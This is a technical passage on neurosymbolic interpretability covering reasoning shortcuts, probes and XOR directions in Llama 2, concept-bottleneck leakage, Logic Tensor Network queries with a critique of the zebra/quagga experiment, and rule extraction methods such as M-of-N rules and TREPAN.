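- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g in the training data.

This is a simplified form of the definition in the 2026 overview. An earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), defined a shortcut in terms of training, as an extractor that fits the training answers as well as any other but doesn't match the true concepts. Better optimisation therefore won't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut already does as well as possible on the measure used in training.

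The 2023 paper also showed how to count shortcuts by going through every possible α and keeping those that satisfy the second condition. If M states lead to the same answer, they contribute a factor of M^M, which grows very fast. For example, the car could have a third symbol, for a green light, and go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. Seven of the eight possible states would then mean "stop", and the number of mappings that give perfect answers would rise from 27 to 7^7, or 823,543.

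Gaps in the training data allow more mappings. If no training picture shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor can output anything for that state, and the 27 mappings of the simpler car become 36. Filling the gaps only brings the number back to 27. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two tasks whose training data covered every combination of concepts: adding two handwritten digits, and finding whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. For each of three neurosymbolic systems, they trained models until 30 had a nearly perfect fit, then checked the symbols. Every model had learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, as had 82.9%, 96.7% or 100% of models on the addition task, depending on the system.

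All of these shortcuts disappeared when the architecture forced the network to read each digit or bit separately. For example, suppose a rule depends only on whether two bits differ. An extractor that looks at both bits at once can read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10, which gives 16 valid mappings. An extractor that applies the same reader to each bit has only two, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. This is a strong remedy when the input comes in separate pieces, but objects in a street scene, such as a pedestrian and a traffic light, appear in the same image.

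The surviving two-bit shortcut is a symmetry of the rule: exchange the two values everywhere and every answer stays the same. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, build their analysis on such symmetries. In their opening example, four outputs of a network should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with each digit used once. The rules require the first and last outputs to sum to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight of the 24 possible assignments satisfy both rules. Fixing one middle output as 1 leaves two of them. (Takemura and colleagues give four, which is right only if two outputs may share a digit.)

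Takemura and colleagues prove that swapping symbols two at a time isn't enough to rule out symmetries. If a rule set fixes every meaning, every such swap breaks the rules, but even when every swap does, a longer cycle of exchanges can leave the rules true. Rock, paper, scissors is an example. Swapping "rock" and "paper" makes the rules false, but replacing "rock" with "paper", "paper" with "scissors" and "scissors" with "rock" keeps all three true.

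Deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings is coNP-complete. An alternative assignment of meanings is quick to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm for every large rule set that none exists. For moderate cases, Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to search for alternatives, and a repair procedure adds rules until only the intended assignment remains.

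### What pins the meanings down

The most natural remedy is to train the same symbols on several tasks, though this separates two states only if at least one task treats them differently. If the car trains on the emergency rule as well as the ordinary one, it must report a red light alone correctly, because that is the only state that requires "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency. It can still confuse "pedestrian only" with "both", since the two rules treat them alike, so 4 of the 27 mappings remain. None of the three wrong ones would cause an accident under either rule, but each would sometimes misreport the traffic light.

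Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on a few pairs of handwritten digits and measured the symbols with the F1 score, which is high only if most detections are correct and most true cases are detected. The systems scored about 0% when trained to predict only the sum, 37.6% to 78.1% when trained on only the product, and 98.3% to 99.8% when trained on both. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way. Arithmetic has many such tasks, but there may not be as many in medicine or driving.

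An alternative is to label the concepts directly. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, the system DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 71.4% on the car's actions but only 39.4% on the concepts when it was trained on the actions alone. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. The labels didn't help with turning left, because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many pictures where they were present, and the network learned this mistake.

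How far can a handful of labels go? Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one labelled picture per concept as a prototype. The network turns each picture into a vector, and the probability of a concept depends on how close the vector is to that concept's prototype:

p(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²)

Here d_c is the distance to the prototype for concept c, and the sum runs over all competing concepts k. If a picture is at squared distance 1 from the prototype "3" and squared distance 3 from the prototype "8", with no other candidates, p("3") is 0.88. During training the rules still push the picture towards concepts that give the right answer, but most strongly towards those whose prototypes it already resembles. In an ordinary network, by contrast, the few labelled pictures don't directly influence how training changes the classification of an unlabelled one.

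They tested this on digit addition. The training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. This restriction allows a shortcut, because a model can mistake two even digits that sum to 12 for two odd digits with the same sum. One labelled picture per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96%. On a task with coloured shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%.

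Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested a simpler use of the same labels, training an ordinary network on the labelled pictures and altered copies of them before applying the rules. This network scored 55% on the digits, well below the prototype system, but 91% on the shapes, so nearly all the benefit on the shapes came from having labels at all. When one shape concept had no labelled picture, the prototype system's score fell to 65%, and when two had none, it fell to 42%.

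On the driving scenes, 126 annotated pictures raised the concept score only from 8% to 16%, and the spread between runs was about as large as the scores themselves. (The unaided system scored 39.4% in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of driving results aren't comparable.) With prototypes, the system merged different concepts into one less often. But the theory behind prototypes assumes that all pictures of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for the digit 3 but much less so for "obstacle".

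Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, store a list of concept assignments that satisfy the rules and train the network towards those that best match the prototypes. With one labelled picture per concept, plus altered copies, digit accuracy was 96% on the even-and-odd task and 99% on small Sudoku boards. A similar search without prototypes reached 27% and 32%. The new method's concept scores are roughly the same as those of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, but it doesn't need a new training formula for each task.

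### Directions the network may not use

A probe is trained on concept labels, so its symbol gets its meaning from those labels rather than from the final answer. It can still mislead by accurately detecting information that the network doesn't use.

Experiments in 2024 tested the language model Llama 2 13B on statements about where cities are. Half of the statements contained "not", such as the statement that Oslo is not in Venezuela. Half began with "Alice:" and the others with "Bob:". For each statement, the experimenter recorded the activation vector at the final full stop in layer 14, then trained probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Surprisingly, a probe could also detect the exclusive-or of the first two properties, which is true when a statement begins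 with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both.

There is no obvious reason for a language model to represent this. If a layer had one direction for "Alice" and another for "not", and nothing else that depended on them, a flat boundary could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75% of examples if the combinations were equally common. But the probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every case the experimenter tried, including random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

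Perhaps any large network contains so many directions that some will match an exclusive-or by chance. To test this, the experimenter shuffled Llama's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for the exclusive-or no longer exceeded 75%, so the direction seems to depend on training. This doesn't entirely rule out chance, because a small follow-up with random networks found that exclusive-ors became readable when the input repeated each feature many times, as language models may do internally.

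Another explanation is interference. If "Alice" and "not" share some machinery, the pattern for "not" will be slightly different when "Alice" is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. The four-unit layer from earlier, in which activations can't exceed 1.0, shows how little it takes. The patterns are (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.0) for "horse-like", (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5) for "striped" and, because of the ceiling, (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5) for both. Now take this weighted sum:

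−4.07 × unit 1 + 6.67 × unit 3 − 5.19 × unit 4

The value is about 1 for a brown horse or a striped cushion, and about 0 for a zebra or an empty picture. A probe could therefore detect "horse-like or striped, but not both" without error, even though the layer has no mechanism for that concept. The pattern arises only because a unit reached its limit.

The experimenter leaned towards a related account, in which the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with "Alice and not", and the probe adds up their weak signals. Others suggested that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might need any of them. On that view, there would be a reason for the direction to exist even if the model never used it. We can't tell from the evidence which account is right, and the finding may not hold generally. In a first attempt to repeat it in another model, with product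 reviews in place of cities, probes read each simple concept with over 90% accuracy but the exclusive-or with at most 75%, no better than the baseline.

If such directions are common, an explainer has many more candidates to sort through. A hundred concepts have 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have an accurate probe. These directions also give probes a new way to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose someone trains a probe for "true" only on statements without "not". In those statements, "true" and the exclusive-or of "true" and "not" always agree, so the probe may rely on both. In statements with "not", the two always disagree. If they vary equally strongly, they cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

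In practice, the simple concepts seem to vary more strongly than the exclusive-or. The directions along which the activations varied most included "Alice" and "not", while the exclusive-or appeared only further down the list. If the exclusive-or direction is half as strong as the one for "true", and a probe weights each in proportion to its strength, the probe's sum for true statements is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 when the two agree and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 when they disagree. The probe is still right when they disagree, but by a smaller margin. This only partly fits the results. A probe for truth trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it.

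Even a perfectly accurate probe for "true" or "striped" is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that concept. To show that it does, researchers have to change the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Extra information in the scores

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are one way to make sure that a network uses its named concepts. Their first stage is a network that turns a picture into a score for each concept, and their second stage predicts the answer from those scores alone. A model for identifying birds might have scores for wing colour and beak shape. Unlike the systems that learn shortcuts, these models normally train on labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. A user can inspect the scores, correct any wrong ones and see how the prediction changes.

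The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a score between 0 and 1 can carry much more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the only concept is "striped" and the model has to distinguish zebras from tigers. Both are striped, so a second stage that received only "yes" would have to guess. But if the first network gives zebras a score of 0.97 and tigers 0.91, a second stage with a threshold at 0.94 identifies every animal. The concept still appears to be perfectly grounded, because every score rounds correctly to "yes". Researchers use the term "leakage" when a score carries extra information in this way, here the animal's species.

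Leakage undermines the correction that the bottleneck was supposed to allow. A user who sees a score of 0.91 for "striped" on a tiger might raise it to 1, knowing that tigers are striped, and the model would then output "zebra".

Training both stages together encourages such codes, because any difference between scores that helps with the answer lowers the training error. Leakage can also arise when the first stage trains only on concept labels. If tigers' stripes are harder to detect than zebras', the detector will give tigers lower stripe scores, and the second stage can use that difference to tell the two animals apart. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes most of this leakage, but it also discards real uncertainty about faint stripes and lowers any accuracy that depended on the code. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and the difference measures how much of the model's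 success the named concept can't account for.

Real systems show a similar trade-off. In the driving experiments, Marconato and colleagues also trained a concept extractor on concept labels alone, froze it and let the rules derive the actions. This system scored 60.3% on the concepts and 64.8% on the actions. Letting the action labels influence the extractor's training raised the action score by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the concept score by 20.9. Shortcuts could also have changed the symbols' meanings, so these differences don't measure leakage alone. But they do show how strongly training can push named symbols to encode whatever helps with the answer. Galván-López and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models as prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

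### Concepts without names

The zebra and tiger model leaks because its vocabulary is too small. With a second concept, "orange", it could have distinguished the two animals without a code. So before attributing a leak to poor grounding of the existing symbols, one should check whether those symbols are sufficient for the task.

Yeh and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2020. For each picture, they keep only the scores along a set of concept vectors. They then train a function to rebuild the layer's activations from those scores as well as it can, and let the rest of the network finish the computation. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the original:

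completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network identifies ten kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. If the concept scores alone give 70% accuracy, completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. The remaining quarter of the network's accuracy above chance depends on something outside the concept vocabulary.

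A high completeness score is harder to interpret than a low one. If each symbol's score is a plain projection, 512 random directions in a layer of 512 units will almost certainly allow an exact reconstruction, and so reach a completeness of 1, even though none of them has a meaningful name. Leakage also inflates completeness, since a finely graded score for "striped" may preserve the difference between zebras and tigers. The car that reports every hazard as a red light likewise loses no accuracy when its decisions are based only on its symbols. Completeness can show that symbols are missing, provided that something else has established what the existing ones mean.

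If words are missing, the network may be using a concept that people have but nobody listed, or one that people don't have. Chess is a good place to look for the second kind because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In work first posted in 2023, Schut and colleagues searched its internal activations for concept vectors that distinguish the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected.

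Most such vectors would be of no use to a person, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network, after training on example positions, chose better moves in new positions that involved the same concept. It counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could express it better than patterns from human games.

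Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles built around them, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first. With so few players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to an odd style of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that people can understand concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't cover. In Harnad's terms, the grandmasters were acquiring a detector from examples before anyone had attached a symbol to it.

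*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that human words and machine concepts divide the world differently, so describing one in terms of the other will often be misleading. It recommends coining new words, as people do when a useful idea has no short name. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

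As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary, training only each word's vector and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word let a user control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers to the same question more varied. These are modest examples, since English can already express both ideas, and they concern what a person wants to tell the model more than what the model has learned. A new word also has to pass the tests that the old ones failed. Just as "red light" worked on every road until the ambulance came, a new word may work in every prompt that somebody has tried, yet what it represents in the model may still differ from what the person means by it.

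## Querying a network with logical formulas

Even if a symbol means what people take it to mean, so that the probe for "striped" responds only to stripes, researchers still don't know how the network combines stripes with other concepts. They can investigate this by writing a formula, evaluating it on a large set of pictures and measuring how close it comes to being true. Probes and network outputs give degrees of truth, so the formula's connectives have to work on degrees too.

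### Turning a formula into a number

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) is a framework that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016. It replaces each logical connective with arithmetic. For two statements with degrees of truth a and b, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these operations:

| Formula | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
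| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab |

If every degree is 0 or 1, the results match ordinary logic. The last formula equals 1 − a(1 − b), so the truth of an "if" statement falls below 1 only to the extent that its condition is true and its conclusion is false.

Take a photograph of a zebra. One probe gives "horse-like" a degree of 0.9, another gives "striped" 0.8, and the network's "zebra" output is 0.95. The rule "if horse-like and striped, then zebra" works out as follows:

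horse-like and striped = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

if that, then zebra = 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.964

"For every x" needs a single number for a whole set of pictures. LTN takes each picture's shortfall from perfect truth and computes a generalised mean of the shortfalls:

for all = 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average truth value. With p = 2, it is one minus the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest truth value in the set. The table applies the rule to four pictures, using invented numbers.

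| Picture | Horse-like | Striped | "Zebra" output | Horse-like and striped | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Brown horse | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Tiger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Horse in a striped blanket | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

For the same network and pictures, the rule scores 0.79 with p = 1, 0.67 with p = 2 and 0.35 as p approaches infinity, so readers need to know p to interpret a score. The formula is still in use, for example in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies LTN to records such as loan applications.

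Researchers chose operations such as products and generalised means largely because networks can train on them. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) compares the alternatives. If "for all" is computed as the lowest truth value, training acts only on the worst case, which may be a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red. The Łukasiewicz version of "for all" gives a training signal for only 1/n! of the possible combinations of n truth values, or about one in 3.6 million for ten pictures. These are good reasons to train with products and generalised means, but they are not evidence that a network combines concepts by multiplying them. The product also treats the two concepts as if they were independent.

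### The zebra and the quagga

Researchers usually use LTN to train a network on data and rules together. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) instead applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier already trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and equids (the horse family), using 150 pictures of each concept and an equal number of negative examples. For "zebra" they used the network's own output. They used the operations in the first table, with p = 2.

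Their main query was the rule "if equid and striped, then zebra", which scored 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet pictures. They concluded that the network classifies any striped, horse-like object as a zebra.

They then tried a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat. The probes detected an equid and stripes, and the network labelled the picture "zebra". The label is defensible, since biologists classify the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra. But a user might want a narrower category, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added two more probes, for "black and white" and "colourful", and wrote a new rule:

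for every x: if Equid(x) and Stripe(x) and not BlackAndWhite(x), then not Zebra(x)

This rule scored 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after five iterations of training on it. The network's "zebra" output for the quagga was now 0.08, while "equid and stripe" was still true of the picture to degree 0.97. The network apparently still recognised a striped, horse-like animal but no longer classified it as a zebra.

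The demonstration is attractive because a user can query the network in terms of concepts and, if they dislike the answer, change the network with one line of logic. How much a user can learn about the network from the scores depends on which pictures were used to compute them.

### Rules that are true because nothing tests them

An "if" statement counts as true wherever its condition is false. A sofa is neither horse-like nor striped, so a picture of one satisfies the zebra rule regardless of how the network handles zebras. This is normal in logic, where a single counterexample makes a universal statement false no matter how many sofas satisfy it. But when the rule's truth values are averaged over all the pictures, the sofas count as successes.

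Suppose 100 of 3,000 pictures show striped, horse-like animals, and the network labels none of them "zebra". The rule fails on every picture to which it applies. With p = 2, its score is

1 − √(100/3,000) ≈ 0.82

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of relevant pictures. In every row, the rule fails completely whenever its condition is true.

| Relevant pictures among 3,000 | Score with p = 1 | Score with p = 2 |
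|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The standard ImageNet classification task has 1,000 categories, including "zebra", so 3,000 pictures drawn evenly from them would contain about three zebras. If those were the only striped, horse-like animals in the set, a network that never recognised a zebra would score 0.97.

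Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report how many of their 3,000 pictures met the rule's condition. With p = 2, a score of 0.98 allows at most one complete failure. That would be excellent evidence for the rule if 100 pictures showed zebras, but if only three did, the network could have failed on one of them. The score could also come from thousands of tiny shortfalls, because a probe rarely outputs exactly zero for a picture without a zebra.

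The paper also leaves its "for all" ambiguous, describing it only as a generalised mean and referring to LTN for the details. It probably uses the usual method, which averages how far each truth value falls short of 1. If it instead uses the generalised mean of the truth values themselves, as LTN does for "there exists", a rule that failed on all 100 relevant pictures would have scored 0.98.

### Guarded quantifiers

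Badreddine and colleagues already had a way to keep irrelevant cases out of the mean. A guarded quantifier first selects the items that meet a condition and then evaluates the conclusion on those items alone:

for every x such that Horse(x) and Striped(x): Zebra(x)

Ordinary logic treats this guarded version as equivalent to the "if" version, but in LTN the two can give different results. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three items, for which the conclusion is true to degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Only the second and third items meet the condition. With a plain average, the "if" version gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83, while the guarded version gives (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. For the 100 misclassified zebras, switching to the guarded version lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.

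A guard in LTN must be either true or false for each picture, whereas a probe gives a degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In the table of four pictures, a cut-off of 0.5 for "horse-like and striped" keeps the zebra and the horse in the blanket, and the guarded rule scores 0.43 with p = 2. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps only the horse in the blanket, and the score drops to 0.20. A cut-off of 0.85 keeps no pictures, and LTN then returns 1 because a statement about every member of an empty set is true. Reports of a guarded score should therefore include the cut-off and the number of pictures that passed it.

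*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends LTN to data with an internal order, such as video frames. One of its rules is that a drawing that is complete in one frame stays complete in the next. Eight frames form 64 ordered pairs, and a guard limits the rule to the 7 pairs of consecutive frames. *sLTN* also allows "soft" guards, which give each case a weight between 0 and 1 instead of simply including or excluding it, although only some ways of averaging support them.

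A soft guard would avoid an arbitrary cut-off in the zebra query, but the small weights of many irrelevant pictures can add up. If 30 of 3,000 pictures show zebras and have a weight of 1, and the others each have a weight of 0.01, the others make up about half the total weight. Since their "zebra" outputs are close to zero, they would lower the score instead of inflating it.

### Which pictures gave 0.09?

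The new rule about colour scored 0.09 before retraining. It couldn't have scored so low on a broad selection of ImageNet pictures, because most of them show nothing striped and horse-like and would have pushed the score towards 1.

With p = 2, a score of 0.09 means the average squared shortfall was 0.91², or 0.83. No shortfall can exceed 1, so more than three quarters of the pictures must have had a shortfall above 0.5. On each of those, the probes must have detected a striped equid that wasn't black and white while the network classified it as a zebra. The pictures were clearly a special set, but neither the 2021 paper nor the later journal article, *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, identifies it.

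The quagga picture alone would fit, since its shortfall could easily have been 0.91 before retraining. The reported values imply that its shortfall after retraining was at most 0.97 × 0.08, or about 0.08, so the rule would be true of the picture to a degree of at least 0.92, close to the reported 0.94. A collection of quagga pictures would also fit, as would photographs of ordinary zebras that the probes classified as colourful.

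The two colour probes share an output function that makes their degrees add up to 1, so a picture is "not black and white" to the same degree that it is "colourful". A photograph of a zebra on green grass is colourful even though the animal is black and white. If the probes respond to the whole photograph, training on the new rule will push the network to stop classifying ordinary zebras as zebras.

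The 0.98 and the 0.09 almost certainly come from different sets of pictures and so can't be compared directly. Changing the pictures can move a rule's score from near 1 to near 0, even if the network stays the same.

The second note in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* concedes part of this by distinguishing the evaluated formula, which covers the available examples, from the logical statement, which covers a possibly infinite set. Given this distinction, "for every x" in the zebra experiment should be read as "on average, over these 3,000 pictures". The note also conjectures, without proof, that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what the network can generalise to.

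Smaller samples make the problem worse. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* notes that a formula's truth value changes when researchers evaluate it on different random batches of data. If one picture in a thousand shows a zebra, about nine in ten batches of 100 pictures contain none, so researchers can't use those batches to test the rule.

### Does the network compute "and"?

Even with a well-chosen set of pictures and a guard, a high score for "if horse-like and striped, then zebra" doesn't establish that the network combines the two concepts. A network that labels every picture "zebra" satisfies the rule perfectly, and so does one that looks only for stripes. Queries in the opposite direction can separate these cases, provided that the pictures include tigers and brown horses:

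| Query | Network needs both concepts | Network needs only stripes | Network always outputs "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If horse-like and striped, then zebra | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| If zebra, then striped | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If zebra, then horse-like | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Later work used the same method to run queries in both directions on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, "if machine, concrete and box, then factory" scored 0.97. In reverse, "if factory, then machine" scored 0.92, while the same query scored 0.86 for concrete and only 0.46 for boxes. The low score is the most informative, because pictures that don't meet the "if" condition can only raise the score. With p = 2, a score of 0.46 means that the rule was not fully true for at least 583 of the 2,000 pictures, so there must have been many apparent factories without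 detectable boxes. "Factory" was also a probe in this experiment, so the queries show how several probes' outputs go together and don't explain a decision that CLIP made.

The same problem affects a comparison with TCAV, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to a concept. The researchers used 30 pictures of zebras to calculate TCAV scores and fuzzy truth values for three concepts in nine layers of GoogLeNet. The TCAV scores varied widely between layers while the truth values were stable, which the researchers counted as an advantage of the logical method.

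However, the two methods measure different things. If the network recognises every picture as a zebra, the formula "if zebra, then striped" has the value 1 − 1 + 1 × b, which equals b, the output of the stripe probe. A stable score then shows that a probe can detect stripes equally well in all nine layers, but not that later layers use them. TCAV's scores are harder to interpret because they vary between layers, but they measure an effect on the output.

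A test with a planted error gives the logical method better support. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to confuse huskies with wolves by showing it wolves only in snow and huskies only without snow. The researchers who compared the method with TCAV repeated the experiment, using 80 training pictures and a simple classifier on top of features from Google's Inception network. They trained a probe to detect snow, then queried the classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that included huskies and other dogs. The queries indicated that the pictures classified as wolves contained snow, and that the classifier didn't classify pictures with snow as dogs. For one husky in the snow, the probe detected snow and the classifier classified the dog as a wolf.

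Here the experimenters knew the right answer in advance, and the queries found it. LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, highlights the parts of one picture that influenced the output, and the viewer must notice that those parts are snow. A formula refers to snow explicitly and covers many pictures at once, but only if somebody thinks to ask about snow.

The test pictures must also separate the two explanations. If they show only 100 wolves in snow and 100 huskies on grass, a classifier that detects snow and one that recognises the animals give identical answers, so every formula about snow and wolves gets the same score for both. With 50 huskies in snow added, the guarded rule "every picture with snow gets the label 'wolf'" still scores 1 for the snow detector but only 0.42 for the animal classifier.

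The zebra experiment has no comparable contrast apart from the quagga. Suppose GoogLeNet recognises zebras by the shape of the face and mane, and no later layer uses the stripes that the probe detects. Since zebras have all these features, "if horse-like and striped, then zebra" would still be true of every zebra picture. The formula would describe a regularity in the network's answers, which is what Harnad called behaving in accordance with a rule. Only changing the stripes would show whether they contribute to the answer.

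### What retraining on a rule changes

Querying does not change the network, because the probes only read its activations. Retraining changes its weights to make the chosen rule truer. The new rule about quaggas has the form "if c, then not zebra", which is true to degree 1 − cz, where c is the truth of the condition and z is the "zebra" output. Training can raise this value by lowering either c or z. If c is 0.97 and z is 0.94, a small reduction in either one raises the value by almost the same amount. The network could therefore satisfy the rule by no longer representing the quagga as striped.

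After retraining, "equid and stripe" was still true of the quagga picture to degree 0.97, while the "zebra" output had fallen to 0.08. This is evidence that retraining changed the classification and left the concepts in place.

An even simpler way to satisfy the rule is never to output "zebra". Wagner and d'Avila Garcez interpret the score of 0.94 as a sign that the network now counts only black-and-white striped equids as zebras, but this would also be true if it counted no animals as zebras. Neither the paper nor the journal article reports how many ordinary zebras the network still recognised, or whether its accuracy on other categories changed. A user could guard against this failure by adding a second rule, "if equid, striped and black and white, then zebra", and by keeping labelled zebras in the training data.

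He, Dai and Li (2022) found in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that networks do take such shortcuts. They trained a network on artificial data consisting of blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars, with labels for the shapes and a single rule linking "blue" and "circle". The network initially predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the rule it avoided predicting blue for anything. In one case it also got shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

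Most of the pressure to lower "blue" came from objects to which the rule didn't apply. For example, if the network considers a green square blue to degree 0.05 and a circle to degree 0.05, then "if blue, then circle" is already true of the square to degree 0.95. Lowering "blue" slightly still raises that value 19 times as fast as raising "circle" by the same amount. Each green square, red triangle and grey star pushes "blue" down in this way, and together they can outweigh the few blue circles.

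He and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring or down-weighting examples on which the rule was already nearly true. In one test, they arranged everyday pictures into addition problems, with each category of picture standing for a digit. With one labelled picture per category, the standard method reached 19% accuracy and theirs reached 86%. The benefit depends heavily on the rules. When the rules stated only each category's broader group, such as that sharks are fish, category accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

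Guarded quantifiers help for a similar reason. Pictures that fail the guard's condition contribute nothing to training. The yes-or-no selection also passes no training signal back to the probes, so training does not directly push them to make the condition false. With the guard "equid, striped and not black and white", the rule would act only on the "zebra" output for pictures that pass.

If retraining changes only the layers after the probes, the probes receive the same activation vectors as before and their symbols keep their groundings. If it changes earlier layers, the old probes may no longer detect what they did, and someone has to retest them on labelled pictures. Either way, a score of 0.94 on the retraining pictures measures how well the network learned an imposed rule. To test whether it learned the intended distinction, a user would need new pictures of brown and black-and-white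 striped equids, against both plain and colourful backgrounds.

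## Extracting rules from a network

Rule extraction searches for a formula, whereas a user who queries a network with a formula has to think of it first. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, 79 of which extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks. Rule sets and decision trees are the most common form of explanation across all the studies reviewed.

### Reading the weights or testing the answers

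Since the 1990s, researchers have classified extraction methods by the evidence they use. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) gives the usual names for the three classes: decompositional methods generate rules from a network's weights, pedagogical methods generate them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods combine the two.

A network's weights can be translated into rules. For example, a single unit might have inputs that are all 0 or 1 and switch on when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If setting certain inputs to 1 is enough to exceed the threshold whatever the values of the others, the rule is that the unit is on when all of those inputs are 1. Early decompositional methods listed such sets of inputs one by one, which was slow because the number of possible sets doubles with each extra input.

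Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of the listed rules were nearly identical. One unit gave four rules, each requiring a different set of three conditions from B, C, D and "not E". A single M-of-N rule replaces all four by requiring at least 3 of these 4 conditions to hold.

Their method looks for M-of-N rules directly. It groups a unit's inputs by weight, gives every input in a group the group's average weight, removes groups that can't affect the unit's output, and retrains only the thresholds. In one example, a unit has four inputs with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy inputs make 12.2 on their own, so the light inputs never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

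One test problem was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Listing sets produced 322 rules, which matched the network on 87% of the training examples. The M-of-N rules matched it on 99%, and there were fewer of them than the hand-written rules the researchers had used to set up the network.

Those hand-written rules also supplied names for the units. The names remain valid only if training doesn't change what each unit responds to. Towell and Shavlik found that this was usually true of their networks, but reasoning shortcuts show that it isn't true in general.

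A second problem was to find the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out before making a protein. Here the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of examples overall, but on only 31% of those the network got wrong. Someone using the rules to investigate one of the network's mistakes would therefore usually get an explanation of a different answer.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree. Each answer to a question in the tree leads to another question or to a label, and the questions can be M-of-N conditions. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. When too few real examples reach that point in the tree, it generates new ones that fit the answers so far and uses the network to label them.

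The tree grows where it can gain the most fidelity. TREPAN gives each point in the tree a priority:

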